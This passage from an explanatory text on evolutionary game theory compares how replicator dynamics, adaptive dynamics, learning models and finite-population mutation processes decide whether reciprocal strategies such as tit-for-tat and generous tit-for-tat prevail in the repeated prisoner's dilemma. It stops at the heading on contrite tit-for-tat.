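Stability tests show whether a population can keep a strategy that everyone already uses, but not which strategy a mixed population will reach, because that depends on how players change strategies. Players may copy successful strategies from a fixed list, small mutations may shift a uniform population step by step, or each player may adjust p and q to raise their own payoff. In models of the same game, reciprocity can survive under one of these processes and disappear under another.

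### Replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics describes a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let xᵢ be the share of players who use strategy i, fᵢ their average payoff, and φ the average payoff of the whole population. The share then changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)

Under the replicator equation, if 20% of players use a strategy that earns 1.5 when the average is 1, its share initially grows at a rate of ten percentage points per unit of time. The equation can represent either reproduction or imitation. It doesn't introduce new strategies or completely remove existing ones, so a strategy can shrink to a tiny share and recover later.

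In a population of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players in the infinitely repeated donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, TFT, once common enough, displaces ALLD, ALLC displaces TFT, and ALLD displaces ALLC. Sigmund shows that the three shares then circle endlessly around a balance point of about one third each, provided TFT starts above about 1% of the population. Otherwise, ALLD takes over. Nowak and Sigmund, in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found stable mixtures and multiple equilibria among strategies that use only the last move.

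### The 1992 simulation

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation applied replicator dynamics to a hundred reactive strategies. They drew 99 at random from the unit square and added (0.99, 0.01), which is almost TFT. All hundred began with equal shares and played the infinitely repeated game with Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, the strategy closest to ALLD at first seemed about to eliminate all the others. After some time, the near-TFT strategy began to spread and looked like the winner. Much later it declined too, and the strategy closest to (1, 1/3), which is GTFT for these payoffs, replaced everything else. htpusa's *reactive-PD* provides MATLAB code for rerunning the simulation.

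Defection does well at first because a randomly drawn strategy is as likely to reward defection as to punish it. Against such opponents, an ALLD player earns 3 points per round on average, a TFT player about 2.2 and an ALLC player 1.5. But as ALLD spreads, it eliminates the forgiving strategies it exploits, and ALLD players then mostly meet one another and earn 1 point per round.

To study the later steps exactly, Núñez Rodríguez and Neves reduced the hundred strategies to three: ALLD, a near-TFT strategy and a generous strategy (1, q). Their payoff formulas give these values for q = 0.3, where each row shows what one strategy earns against the others:

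| | Against near-TFT | Against ALLD | Against generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near-TFT, (0.99, 0.01)** | 2.25 | 0.99 | 2.996 |
| **ALLD, (0, 0)** | 1.04 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| **Generous, (1, 0.3)** | 2.95 | 0.70 | 3.00 |

Against an ALLD player, a near-TFT player earns only 0.01 less per round than another ALLD player would, and near-TFT players gain much more than that when they meet one another. In a population of these two strategies, near-TFT therefore spreads once its share exceeds about 0.8%. Generous players lose 0.30 per round against an ALLD player, so without near-TFT they would need a share of about 27% to spread.

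Near-TFT players make it possible for generous players to spread from a much smaller share. Suppose generous players are very rare and everyone else uses near-TFT or ALLD. The strategy with the highest payoff then depends on the share of near-TFT:

| Near-TFT share | Highest payoff |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8% | ALLD |
| 0.8% to 29% | Near-TFT |
| Above 29% | Generous |

Once defectors are scarce, generous players outperform near-TFT players because they end cycles of retaliation. Their lead shrinks to 0.004 when almost everyone is generous and disappears when q is close to 1/3. Sigmund calls TFT's role "catalytic", since GTFT cannot defeat ALLD on its own but can replace TFT after TFT has defeated ALLD.

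Núñez Rodríguez and Neves prove that this sequence does not depend on Axelrod's exact payoffs. Their results cover every prisoner's dilemma in which the average of T and S lies between P and R, provided the near-TFT strategy is close enough to TFT. In any such game, the generous strategy can take over from some range of starting shares if q stays within Molander's limit and the strategy is noticeably more forgiving than near-TFT, which in this example requires q above about 0.14. But a threshold between near-TFT and ALLD always remains, so a population that starts with too few reciprocal players still ends in defection.

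The hand-picked strategy matters a great deal because random draws would usually not include one like it. A randomly drawn strategy has a 1 in 400 chance of falling within 0.05 of the TFT corner in both coordinates, so 99 draws would include such a strategy only about 22% of the time. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's summary of Nowak and Sigmund's results, populations usually evolved towards ALLD and only occasionally reached GTFT through TFT.

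The outcome also depends on the number of strategies. Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014), in *Reactive Strategies*, replaced the random draw with a regular grid over the square, again with equal starting shares and Axelrod's payoffs. In two versions of the dynamics, strategies near GTFT won when the grid divided each side of the square into at most 13 steps, and ALLD-like strategies won on finer grids. Júnior and colleagues explain this using strategies along the bottom edge, where a player almost never forgives. There, more reciprocity is an advantage only when the residents' p is above 1/4. On a coarse grid, a strategy below this threshold may have a neighbour well above it, and ALLD-like players cannot displace that neighbour once it is common. On a fine grid, the steps are too small for a strategy below the threshold to have such a neighbour.

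In a third version, cooperation won only up to 6 steps. It differs from one of the other versions only in dividing every rate of change by the population's average payoff. Since that average is positive, the division alters how fast the population changes but not the path it takes, so both versions should have the same winner. The gap between 6 and 13 probably comes from numerical error, which can easily matter when a strategy has to recover from a tiny share of the population.

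The starting shares of strategies can also decide the outcome when only a few strategies compete. Júnior and colleagues modelled a population with noisy versions of ALLD (0.1, 0.1), ALLC (0.9, 0.9), TFT (0.9, 0.1) and GTFT (0.9, 0.3). About 82% of starting points led to a stable mixture of 87% noisy GTFT and 13% noisy ALLC. The rest led to a population of only noisy ALLD.

### Small mutations in a uniform population

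In adaptive dynamics, everyone uses the same strategy, and mutants differ from it only slightly. A mutant replaces the residents if it earns more against them than they earn against one another. The population moves across the unit square in small steps, always in the direction that most increases a mutant's payoff. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* traces the method's equation to Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund in 1990.

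Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, assume explicitly that games finish quickly compared with the spread of a mutant, and that each mutant succeeds or dies out before the next one appears. They justify using long-run payoffs by saying that payoffs come within 5% of their long-run values in fewer than ten rounds. This is reasonable when r is below about 0.7, but not near TFT, where two players with r = 0.98 who start by cooperating need about 150 rounds.

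By the payoff formula derived earlier, a mutant that cooperates at rate s₁ against residents using (p, q) earns

b·q + (b·r − c)·s₁

The mutant's own strategy affects only s₁, which rises with either of its two probabilities. Differentiating this payoff, and then setting the mutant's strategy equal to the residents', gives Sigmund's equations for the population's path:

dp/dt = q·K and dq/dt = (1 − p)·K

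where K = (b·r − c) / [(1 − r)(1 − r²)]

K has the same sign as r − c/b, so p and q both rise when r > c/b and both fall when r < c/b. Their relative speeds depend on how often players use each probability. A player uses p after the other player cooperates, which happens in a share q/(1 − r) of rounds, and q after the other player defects, which happens in the remaining share, (1 − p)/(1 − r). Selection therefore acts mainly on p when residents mostly cooperate and mainly on q when they mostly defect.

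Dividing one equation by the other gives q·dq = (1 − p)·dp, so (1 − p)² + q² stays constant. This is the squared distance from the TFT corner (1, 0), so the population moves along a circular arc around that corner. With execution errors, the actual probabilities still follow these arcs until they reach ε or 1 − ε. TFT is then at (1 − ε, ε), which is close to the centre of the arcs when errors are rare.

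With c/b = 1/3 and no errors, three starting points lead to very different results:

| Start | r at start | Cooperation rate at start | End | Cooperation rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0.60 | 25% | (1, 0.32) | 100% |
| (0.8, 0.55) | 0.25 | 73% | (0.42, 0.09) | 13% |
| (0.3, 0.2) | 0.10 | 22% | (0.27, 0) | 0% |

The population at (0.8, 0.55) initially cooperates far more than the one at (0.7, 0.1), but its members do not reciprocate enough to make cooperation advantageous. They gain by cooperating less until p and q fall far enough for r to reach 1/3.

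None of these paths ends at TFT, which Sigmund describes as "a pivot, rather than a target, of adaptation". A population that starts near TFT with r above c/b becomes more forgiving while staying the same distance from the TFT corner.

Rare errors add a slow final stage along the edges. On the right-hand edge, where p = 1 − ε, forgiveness changes at the rate ε·K. The population that reached (1, 0.32) therefore moves slowly up until r falls to c/b, which happens at GTFT. On the bottom edge, p changes at the rate ε·K, so the population at (0.27, 0) moves slowly left to ALLD. The population at (0.42, 0.09) is already at rest.

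### Why slightly too much forgiveness brings collapse

K is zero wherever r = c/b, so every reactive equalizer is a rest point. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) prove more generally that among memory-one strategies with all four probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the rest points are exactly the equalizers.

Whether a population returns to a rest point after a small disturbance depends on how r changes. Subtracting the equation for q from the one for p gives

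dr/dt = (p + q − 1)·K

If a disturbance pushes r slightly below c/b, K becomes negative. r then rises back towards c/b if p + q is less than 1, but falls further if p + q is greater than 1. When r is slightly above c/b, these directions are reversed. With c/b = 1/3, equalizers below (2/3, 1/3) on the line are therefore stable against changes in r, and those above it are unstable.

Two players with the same strategy cooperate more than half the time exactly when p + q is greater than 1. All the rest points with high cooperation are therefore unstable, including GTFT, where p + q = 5/3 without errors. A disturbance along the equalizer line leaves r unchanged, so even at the stable points the population does not return to its original position after one.

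GTFT and the lower end of the equalizer line, (1/3, 0), are both 2/3 from the TFT corner, so they lie on the same arc. If everyone becomes slightly more forgiving than GTFT, the population moves onto a slightly larger arc that misses the equalizer line. It follows this arc down to the bottom edge, just left of (1/3, 0), and rare errors then carry it to ALLD. If everyone becomes slightly less forgiving, r is above c/b and errors bring the population back up to GTFT.

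In the donation game, this instability follows by symmetry from the stability lower down the line. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak found that swapping cooperation with defection and reversing time turns every path of adaptive dynamics into another valid path. For reactive strategies, the swap replaces (p, q) with (1 − q, 1 − p). This leaves r unchanged but exchanges the two halves of the equalizer line, so paths that lead into a rest point on one half become paths away from its counterpart on the other.

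Other payoffs change the threshold but not the arcs. In any infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, p and q still rise or fall together, with their speeds in the ratio q to 1 − p. With Axelrod's payoffs, a curve bounds the region in which they rise. It runs from (1/4, 0), the threshold that Júnior and colleagues found on the bottom edge, to (1, 1/3), which is GTFT.

If the donation game may end after any round, p and q rise when δ·r is greater than c/b. Sigmund shows that the probability of cooperating in the first round of this game rises and falls with p and q.

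### Learners who follow their own payoff

Wolfe and Plotkin modelled 2,500 players who each start with a random reactive strategy. In every learning step, each player plays the infinitely repeated donation game with everyone, then changes p and q in the direction that most increases their own average payoff, a procedure called gradient ascent. A fixed learning rate determines how far each player moves for a given gradient. The simulations use b = 1, c = 1/2 and ε = 0.001, which keeps p and q between 0.001 and 0.999.

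When every player had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended at ALLD, with payoffs close to zero. When learning rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, still averaging 0.2, the population approached GTFT. At GTFT each player earns 0.499 per round, compared with 0.4995 when two ALLC players meet.

Forgiveness collapses at first in both populations. Random strategies have an average r of zero, and Wolfe and Plotkin calculate that every player initially gains by lowering both p and q. Fast learners soon reach the bottom edge, where q = ε, and many become defectors. Slow learners have hardly moved by then. As defectors become common, the best change is to lower q and leave p almost the same. Against a population of ALLD players, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that started with a high p can therefore lose their forgiveness while keeping most of their willingness to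 return cooperation.

For a while, all players are on the bottom edge, and only p changes. The population with equal learning rates arrives there with a higher average p, but the population with varied rates has more players with a very high p. To test which difference matters, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates at this point. The population that had started with varied rates still reached GTFT when all its members switched to the same, sufficiently low rate, and the population that had started with equal rates still went to ALLD when its members switched to varied rates. Variation in learning rates therefore has its decisive effect before the players reach the bottom edge.

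In the population with varied rates, highly reciprocal players gradually accumulated near TFT. Once there were enough of them, even defectors gained by becoming more reciprocal, and forgiveness became advantageous too. The players moved through the interior of the square, and all of them had reached the right-hand edge by step 5,800. Their average q was 0.41 at that point and then rose slowly towards GTFT's 0.499.

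### What Wolfe and Plotkin prove

Their first theorem concerns populations on the bottom edge. It compares how strongly highly reciprocal players encourage cooperation with how strongly the others discourage it. If the population average of

(b·r − c)(1 + r)

is positive, and q stays fixed at ε, everyone reaches TFT in finitely many steps. Each step raises every player's reciprocity, which makes the average larger still. The condition for ALLD is stricter because a highly reciprocal player gains far more than a defector from meeting other highly reciprocal players. The theorem therefore divides each positive term by (1 − (1 − 2ε)r)² before taking the average. If the result is negative, everyone reaches ALLD.

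In a population of only TFT and ALLD players, with Wolfe and Plotkin's parameters, the TFT condition holds if just over a third of the players use TFT, while the ALLD condition fails if even one player in 2,500 does. The theorem does not determine what happens between these two fractions.

Neither simulated population met either condition when it reached the bottom edge. The population with equal learning rates met the ALLD condition by step 1,900, so its outcome was certain from then on. The one with varied rates left the edge before meeting the TFT condition. The TFT half of the theorem is also an idealisation, because it holds q at ε and so rules out forgiveness, which increases a player's payoff once everyone's r exceeds c/b.

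The second theorem proves that on the right-hand edge, where p = 1 − ε, the only population in which no one can gain by changing q is one where everyone uses GTFT. If players have different values of q, at least one of them can gain by changing it, because a less forgiving player gains more from highly reciprocal opponents than a more forgiving one does. The theorem doesn't prove that a population will reach this state.

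The simulated population settled slowly. As its average q approached 1/2, some of the most forgiving players gained by lowering p, and the others responded by becoming less forgiving. After 25,000 steps, one player was still away from the edge, at about (0.68, 0.999). Wolfe and Plotkin then followed a weighted sample of 125 players for another ten billion steps, with learning rates a hundred times as high. The sample moved steadily closer to GTFT but did not reach it exactly.

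Wolfe and Plotkin also tested how populations at GTFT respond to disturbances. In one test, they made all 250 players more forgiving by one part in a million. Populations with equal learning rates fell to the bottom edge, from which the first theorem guarantees that they reach ALLD, while those with varied rates recovered after shrinking oscillations. In another, they displaced random groups of players by up to 0.01, in 500 populations of each kind. All players returned to the right-hand edge in every population with varied rates, but none did in populations with equal rates.

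The first of these failures is the collapse mentioned earlier, which is proved only for a population where everyone has the same strategy, with r below c/b, and learns at the same moderate rate. The proof does not cover the random displacements, which leave players with different strategies. There is also no proof that varied learning rates always lead to recovery, or that they carry a random starting population to GTFT. Wolfe and Plotkin do not formally analyze how a large population moves through the interior of the square, so the evidence for that stage comes from simulations.

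Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 players, with 25 starting populations for each combination of benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and variation in learning rates. Cooperation became more common as b/c or the variation in learning rates increased. At some intermediate values of b/c, only populations with widely varying learning rates reached cooperation, and at the lowest values none did. Outcomes were mixed in populations of 10 but almost fully predictable in populations of 1,000.

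### Why the models disagree

Some of these studies use Axelrod's payoffs and others use the donation game, so the exact threshold varies, but in all of them cooperation pays only against players who are reciprocal enough. The models differ mainly in whether enough highly reciprocal players survive the period when defection does best:

| Model | Strategies present | Highly reciprocal players while defection spreads | Outcome |
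|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | Many, from a fixed list | Become rare but can recover | ALLD or GTFT, depending on the list and starting shares |
| Adaptive dynamics | One at a time | Absent if the resident's r is low | Depends on the starting point |
| Learning at equal rates | Many, all changing | Too few keep a high p | ALLD in the main simulation |
| Learning at varied rates | Many, all changing | Slow learners keep a high p | GTFT in the main simulation |

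Replicator dynamics and adaptive dynamics differ most clearly in a population of defectors. Under replicator dynamics, a small group of TFT players can spread because its members earn high payoffs when they meet one another. Adaptive dynamics ignores meetings between mutants, since each mutant is rare, and considers only mutants close to ALLD. These mutants lose by cooperating with the residents, so the population cannot leave ALLD, even though a 1% group of TFT players could displace the defectors.

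The models differ in which new strategies they allow at generous tit-for-tat (GTFT). Replicator dynamics introduces no new strategies, so a population made up only of GTFT players stays that way. In adaptive dynamics, a slightly more forgiving mutant earns the same as GTFT players, and if it replaces them, the population slides towards defection. Learners that all share one strategy and one small learning rate follow the same arcs as adaptive dynamics and are just as vulnerable to this slide. If their learning rates differ, their strategies diverge at the first step.

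Small random changes to players' strategies, like variation in learning rates, can create diversity that rescues cooperation. When Wolfe and Plotkin added such changes to a population with equal learning rates, it also settled close to GTFT. Population size mattered too. Among 1,000 isolated pairs of noisy learners, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation within 1,240 steps.

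## Chance, mutation and cycles in finite populations

Replicator dynamics and adaptive dynamics describe populations so large that chance has no effect. In a finite population, a strategy that earns more than the others can still die out, and one that earns no more can take over. Periods of cooperation and defection then alternate. In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) point out that the lengths of these periods determine how likely we are to see cooperation over time.

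### The chance that one mutant takes over

The Moran process is a standard model of chance in a population of fixed size N. In each step, one randomly chosen player dies and another player's offspring takes the empty place. A player's chance of being the parent is proportional to fitness, which Baek and colleagues define as a constant background level plus w times the player's average payoff, where w is the strength of selection. If w = 0, payoffs don't affect fitness. If w = 0.1 and the background level is 1, someone who earns 2 points per round is 20% fitter than someone who earns nothing.

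Suppose the population contains i mutants, each with fitness fᵢ, and N − i residents, each with fitness gᵢ. If no further mutants appear, one of the two strategies eventually disappears. The probability that a single mutant's strategy replaces the residents' is its fixation probability:

ρ = 1 / (1 + g₁/f₁ + g₁g₂/(f₁f₂) + … + g₁g₂…g_{N−1}/(f₁f₂…f_{N−1}))

If mutants and residents are always equally fit, each of the N terms in the denominator is 1, so ρ = 1/N. A neutral mutant therefore takes over a population of 100 players 1% of the time. Selection favours a mutant if ρ is above 1/N and opposes it if ρ is below.

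A mutant can be more likely than a neutral mutant to reach fixation even if selection opposes it at first. For example, suppose 100 players play the endless donation game with b = 3, c = 1, ε = 0.01 and w = 0.1. In a population of ALLD players, one or two TFT players earn slightly less than the defectors, but three earn more. A lone TFT mutant must therefore spread to three players by chance before selection favors it. Its fixation probability is still 2.3%, more than twice the neutral value, although ALLD is a strict equilibrium.

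### The cycle of ALLD, TFT and ALLC

If mutations are rare enough, each mutant strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so at almost any time, nearly everyone uses the same strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that it is then enough to track which strategy that is. The probability of moving from strategy A to strategy B is the probability that a B mutant appears, multiplied by its fixation probability among A players. These probabilities define a Markov chain with one state per strategy, which gives the share of time the population spends at each strategy in the long run.

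Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations of ALLD, ALLC and TFT players. The populations cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, yet under some conditions the population spent almost all its time at TFT.

Applying the rare-mutation method to the running example shows how this can happen, and how much depends on errors. The table gives fixation probabilities for N = 100 and w = 0.1:

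| Mutant and residents | No errors | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| TFT among ALLD | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| ALLC among TFT | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| ALLD among ALLC | 8.1% | 8.0% |

If both possible mutants are equally likely, the population divides its time as follows:

| | ALLD | TFT | ALLC | Average cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 19% | 73% | 8% | 81% |
| ε = 0.01 | 60% | 22% | 18% | 29% |

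Errors affect the cycle mainly at its second step, where ALLC replaces TFT. Without errors, this replacement happens only by neutral drift, and a TFT population survives 200 mutants on average. It lasts longer in larger populations because the probability of a neutral takeover falls as 1/N. A TFT mutant's chance of displacing ALLD falls only as 1/√N, so TFT's share of the time approaches 100% as N grows. With errors, selection favours ALLC over TFT, so a TFT population survives only about 30 mutants, compared with about 85 for an ALLD population.

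Baek and colleagues found a similar cycle when they added reverse TFT, the fourth deterministic reactive strategy. With N = 100, ε = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the population used ALLD 61.9% of the time. In their model, where payoffs are smaller than in the running example, a TFT mutant replaced ALLD with probability 1.3%. They explain ALLD's dominance by the number of mutants each step requires. A single ALLC player has an advantage among TFT players, and so does a single ALLD player among ALLC players, but TFT needs at least two players to gain an advantage over ALLD. Reverse TFT can also replace ALLC, but defectors then usually replace it, so leaving reverse TFT out of the model changes little.

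### How generosity appears and disappears

When players can use any reactive strategy, generous strategies can take the place of ALLC in the cycle. Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, developed a method in which a computer draws a mutant at random from the whole strategy space and calculates its fixation probability among the current residents. The computer uses that probability to decide whether the mutant replaces them, then draws the next mutant. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* explains that mutants can come from anywhere in the space, unlike in adaptive dynamics. A population of defectors can therefore give way to a TFT-like mutant in one step.

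The running example shows why each stage of the cycle can follow the one before. Each row compares what a lone mutant earns per round with what the residents earn among themselves, with ε = 0.01:

| Residents | Mutant | Mutant's payoff | Residents' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | TFT | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| TFT | (1, 0.5) | 1.914 | 1.000 |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) | 1.964 | 1.961 |
| (1, 0.8) | ALLD | 2.378 | 1.975 |

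The TFT mutant needs some luck at first, but a generous mutant then has a large advantage over TFT. Players who forgive half of all defections are safe from ALLD, but selection barely distinguishes them from players who forgive 80%. With N = 100 and w = 0.1, a mutant that forgives 80% has a fixation probability of about 1% among players who forgive half, almost exactly the neutral value. Drift can therefore make a population either stricter or more forgiving. If forgiveness drifts far enough above the limit of 0.66, defectors have a large advantage and return.

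Imhof and Nowak also ran "knock-out experiments", in which they removed particular strategies. They found that TFT is only a weak catalyst for the emergence of cooperation, while ALLC is a strong catalyst for the emergence of defection. In the 1992 simulation, by contrast, generous strategies needed a near-TFT strategy to spread first. That simulation used a fixed list of strategies, so new reciprocal mutants could not keep appearing.

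Baek and colleagues used the same method to test five million mutants, with N = 100, ε = 0.01 and strong selection (w = 10). They started with a population of defectors and drew each mutant's p and q uniformly between 0 and 1. When the cost was 20% of the benefit, the longest-lasting strategies formed two clusters. One was near ALLD, and the other was along the right-hand edge of the square, where players always return cooperation and forgive some defections. When the cost was 60% of the benefit, the generous cluster shrank and defection dominated. A second calculation, on a grid with steps of 0.02 in p and q, gave similar results.

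Part of this change is geometric. Strategies against which cooperation yields a higher payoff than defection, those with r above c/b, occupy a triangle of area (1 − c/b)²/2. This triangle covers 32% of the square when c/b = 0.2 but only 8% when c/b = 0.6, so random mutation produces a suitable reciprocal strategy much less often at the higher ratio. The range of forgiveness that deters defection is also narrower, so a generous population drifts out of it sooner.

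Very weak selection makes some strategies only slightly more common than others. Baek and colleagues calculated which reactive strategy becomes most common. It is a generous one when c/b is below 1/4, and ALLD when c/b is above 2/5. Between these values, it is a strategy that always defects after cooperation and occasionally cooperates after a defection, so a population using it would cooperate very little.

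### When randomised responses help

Baek and colleagues found that when the cost of cooperation was low, populations with randomised reactive strategies cooperated more than those with only the four deterministic ones. Without randomising, reactive players must forgive every defection or none, so they cannot use strategies like GTFT.

At high costs, the deterministic set did slightly better. With this set, one in three mutants in an ALLD population uses TFT, which can start a new period of cooperation. When mutants come from the whole square, few are close enough to TFT to do this, so it takes longer for one to appear.

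Memory-one players gained nothing from randomising when cooperation had a low cost, because win-stay, lose-shift, a deterministic strategy, already repairs mistakes and resists both ALLC and ALLD. In one of the low-cost calculations by Baek and colleagues, with w = 0.1, no single mutant had a fixation probability above 1/N in a win-stay, lose-shift population. The population used win-stay, lose-shift 26.0% of the time and ALLD 10.9%. With strong selection, the share of win-stay, lose-shift came close to 100%.

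Randomised strategies make win-stay, lose-shift less stable. Some close variants earn only slightly less than it does, so they can take over by chance, and some of these are easier for ALLD to invade. Other approximate versions cooperate after mutual defection only with some probability x. When x is small, two such players can defect for many rounds after a single mistake.

Once c/b exceeds 1/2, ALLD earns more against win-stay, lose-shift than the residents earn among themselves. The approximate versions could then help, because a small enough x makes them unprofitable to exploit. However, they seldom appeared in the simulations, because drawing all four probabilities evenly from 0 to 1 mostly produces intermediate values. Baek and colleagues therefore tried a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. Cooperation rose only marginally for most costs when the error rate was 1%, but much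 more when it was 0.01%, especially at intermediate costs.

These results depend on which mutants appear as well as on which strategies earn the highest payoffs. Fudenberg and Imhof give a numerical example with three strategies and ten players, in a game unrelated to the prisoner's dilemma. The population used one of the strategies 6% of the time when all mutations were equally likely, and 87% of the time when mutations away from that strategy were a hundred times rarer and payoffs were unchanged.

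A strategy can do well even if a known mutant would easily defeat it. Baek and colleagues examined a strategy that cooperates only after a round in which the player cooperated and the opponent defected. ALLD earns more against this strategy than its users earn among themselves, so a stability test that considers every possible mutant would rule it out. But a randomly drawn mutant is almost never exactly ALLD, and against nearly every other mutant the strategy behaves like ALLD. Under weak selection and at intermediate costs of cooperation, selection favoured it more than any other memory-one strategy.

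### Why any error cancels the benefit of repetition for four simple strategies

*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) uses an indicator that, in a large population where everyone plays everyone, equals the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c above which players cooperate more than half the time. Under weak selection, rare mutation and an endless game, the indicator is 5 for deterministic reactive players who make no errors. As soon as they make errors, it becomes infinite, so they do not cooperate more than half the time at any ratio. The lack of intermediate forgiveness also explains this change.

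Counting strategies with different opening moves separately shows where these values come from. Without errors, TFT players who open with cooperation earn b − c among themselves, and those who open with defection earn 0. Because of this gap, selection can favour cooperation when b is large enough. With errors, the opening no longer affects long-run play, and both kinds of TFT player cooperate half the time. The terms containing b then cancel in the weak-selection formula, leaving only the cost of cooperating. ALLC therefore becomes rarer than ALLD, as in a one-shot game.

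The study also covers populations in which players meet only their neighbours in a network. If cooperation in a one-shot game requires b/c to exceed τ, repetition changes this threshold to

(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L)

where L is the indicator. On a network with τ = 10, error-free repetition lowers the threshold to 3.4. Any errors raise L to infinity, which returns the threshold to 10.

The result applies only to players who either always or never forgive. It also assumes weak selection, under which every strategy in the set, including reverse TFT, remains almost equally common.

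### Frequent mutation and large populations

The rare-mutation method leaves out populations in which many strategies are present at once. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated a range of mutation rates in populations of 200 players with reactive strategies and, separately, 100 players with memory-one strategies, drawing mutants evenly from the strategy space. Earlier work had suggested that players who remember one round need a benefit b at least twice the cost c to reach high levels of cooperation. With intermediate mutation rates, cooperation was common even when b was only slightly above c and players used minimal information about past rounds.

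They give two reasons for the effect. The first is that mutation makes defection less stable. In the running example, TFT players outperform ALLD players only once they make up three in a hundred. If mutants are rare, the first TFT player's lineage has to grow to that number by luck, but if they are common, several reciprocal players may appear at about the same time.

A varied group of cooperators is also more resilient than a uniform one. Variety can, for example, slow the drift towards leniency. In a population of (1, 0.5) players, an ALLC mutant earns 0.0045 more per round than the residents. Against an ALLD player, however, it loses 0.96, about twice as much as a (1, 0.5) player loses. If mutation keeps just over 1% of the population at ALLD, ALLC no longer does better than (1, 0.5), so defectors too rare to take over can help preserve reciprocity.

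Mutation helped cooperation less in the small populations when the cost of cooperating was very high. In a further test with 100 players, Tkadlec and colleagues used deterministic memory-two strategies, which respond to both players' moves in the last two rounds. Cooperation evolved at low costs, evolved at moderate costs only with intermediate mutation rates, and hardly evolved at high costs.

In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) overcame this limit with larger populations. The players use memory-one or memory-two strategies, which include the reactive strategies but also many that depend on a player's own past moves. In each generation, every player chooses one partner for an infinitely repeated game and may also be chosen by others. Each player then adopts a random new strategy with probability μ. Otherwise, the player compares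 payoffs with another player and may copy that player's strategy. The probability of copying rises with the payoff difference, and a parameter β sets how steeply.

With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of μ = 0.01, about ten players adopt a random strategy in each generation. Under these conditions, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff throughout the range of prisoner's dilemmas that Nowak tested, and memory-two strategies did so with a few random exceptions. In the donation game, populations of 1,000 and 10,000 cooperated at high rates when the cost was up to 99.7% of the benefit. When the cost was about 95% of the benefit, the median payoff was 54% of the maximum with 100 players, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000.

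To find out why size matters, Nowak measured how long donation-game populations stayed cooperative or defecting. A population counted as cooperative from when its average payoff rose above 90% of the maximum until it fell below 70%, and as defecting from when the payoff fell below 10% until it rose above 30%. Higher mutation rates shortened the defecting periods at every population size, because TFT-like mutants appeared more often. They also shortened the cooperative periods in populations of 100. In populations of 500 or 1,000, cooperative periods stayed about the same length or became longer, because a diverse community slowed the drift towards ALLC.

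For 1,000 players with strong selection (β = 100), the results depended on the mutation rate:

| Mutation rate | Where the population spent its time |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | More in defection than in cooperation |
| 0.005 to 0.05 | Almost all in cooperation |
| Above 0.05 | Almost all in between |

At mutation rates above 0.05, new random strategies appear faster than selection can remove the poor ones. Extremely strong selection also narrows the range of mutation rates that produce cooperation, since a population needs chance events to escape defection.

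Large populations and frequent mutation were not enough on their own. In most of these simulations, each of a mutant's probabilities of cooperating was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.9999 or a random value in between. When Nowak instead drew all of them uniformly, few games reached the maximum payoff. Earlier studies he reviews found less cooperation when mutants resembled their parents, so his results may not apply to populations that change in small steps. They also don't show that large populations restricted to reactive strategies would cooperate at such high costs. The closest evidence for those strategies is the 2023 simulation with 200 players.

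### Learners who remember only their latest payoff

Most of these models assume that players compare average payoffs from many rounds or many partners. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* examines learners who remember only their most recent payoffs. Cooperation still evolves, but the players become less generous. If learners consider only their last interaction, forgiveness can evolve to at most 1/2, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. With average payoffs, the limit is 1 − c/b, which approaches 1 as the benefit grows.

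The threshold of 1/2 arises because learners compare payoffs from a single round. Suppose residents always return cooperation, forgive a defection with probability q, and make almost no mistakes. A resident usually earned b − c in the last round, while a defector earned b with probability q, if the other player forgave, and 0 otherwise. If learners copy whoever earned more, the defector has the higher payoff with probability q and the lower payoff with probability 1 − q, so defection spreads when q exceeds 1/2. The size of b does not affect this result, because learners respond only to which payoff is higher.

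With c = 1, this lowers the limit on forgiveness to 1/2, from 2/3 when b = 3 and from 0.9 when b = 10. Having few partners matters much less if learners can compare payoffs from whole games. Nowak varied how many partners each player chose, from 1 to 100, and found no discernible effect on cooperation. Even a single partner gives a learner a payoff averaged over a whole repeated game, which includes both a defector's gains from forgiveness and its losses from retaliation.

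## Repairing errors by also remembering one's own move

A defection against a reactive player may be an unprovoked attack or a response to that player's own earlier mistake. Reactive players ignore their own moves, so they must treat both cases alike. GTFT players deal with this by forgiving some defections of either kind, which also reduces the expected punishment for attacking them. Players who remember their own moves can accept retaliation that they caused and still punish every other defection.

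### Contrite tit-for-tat

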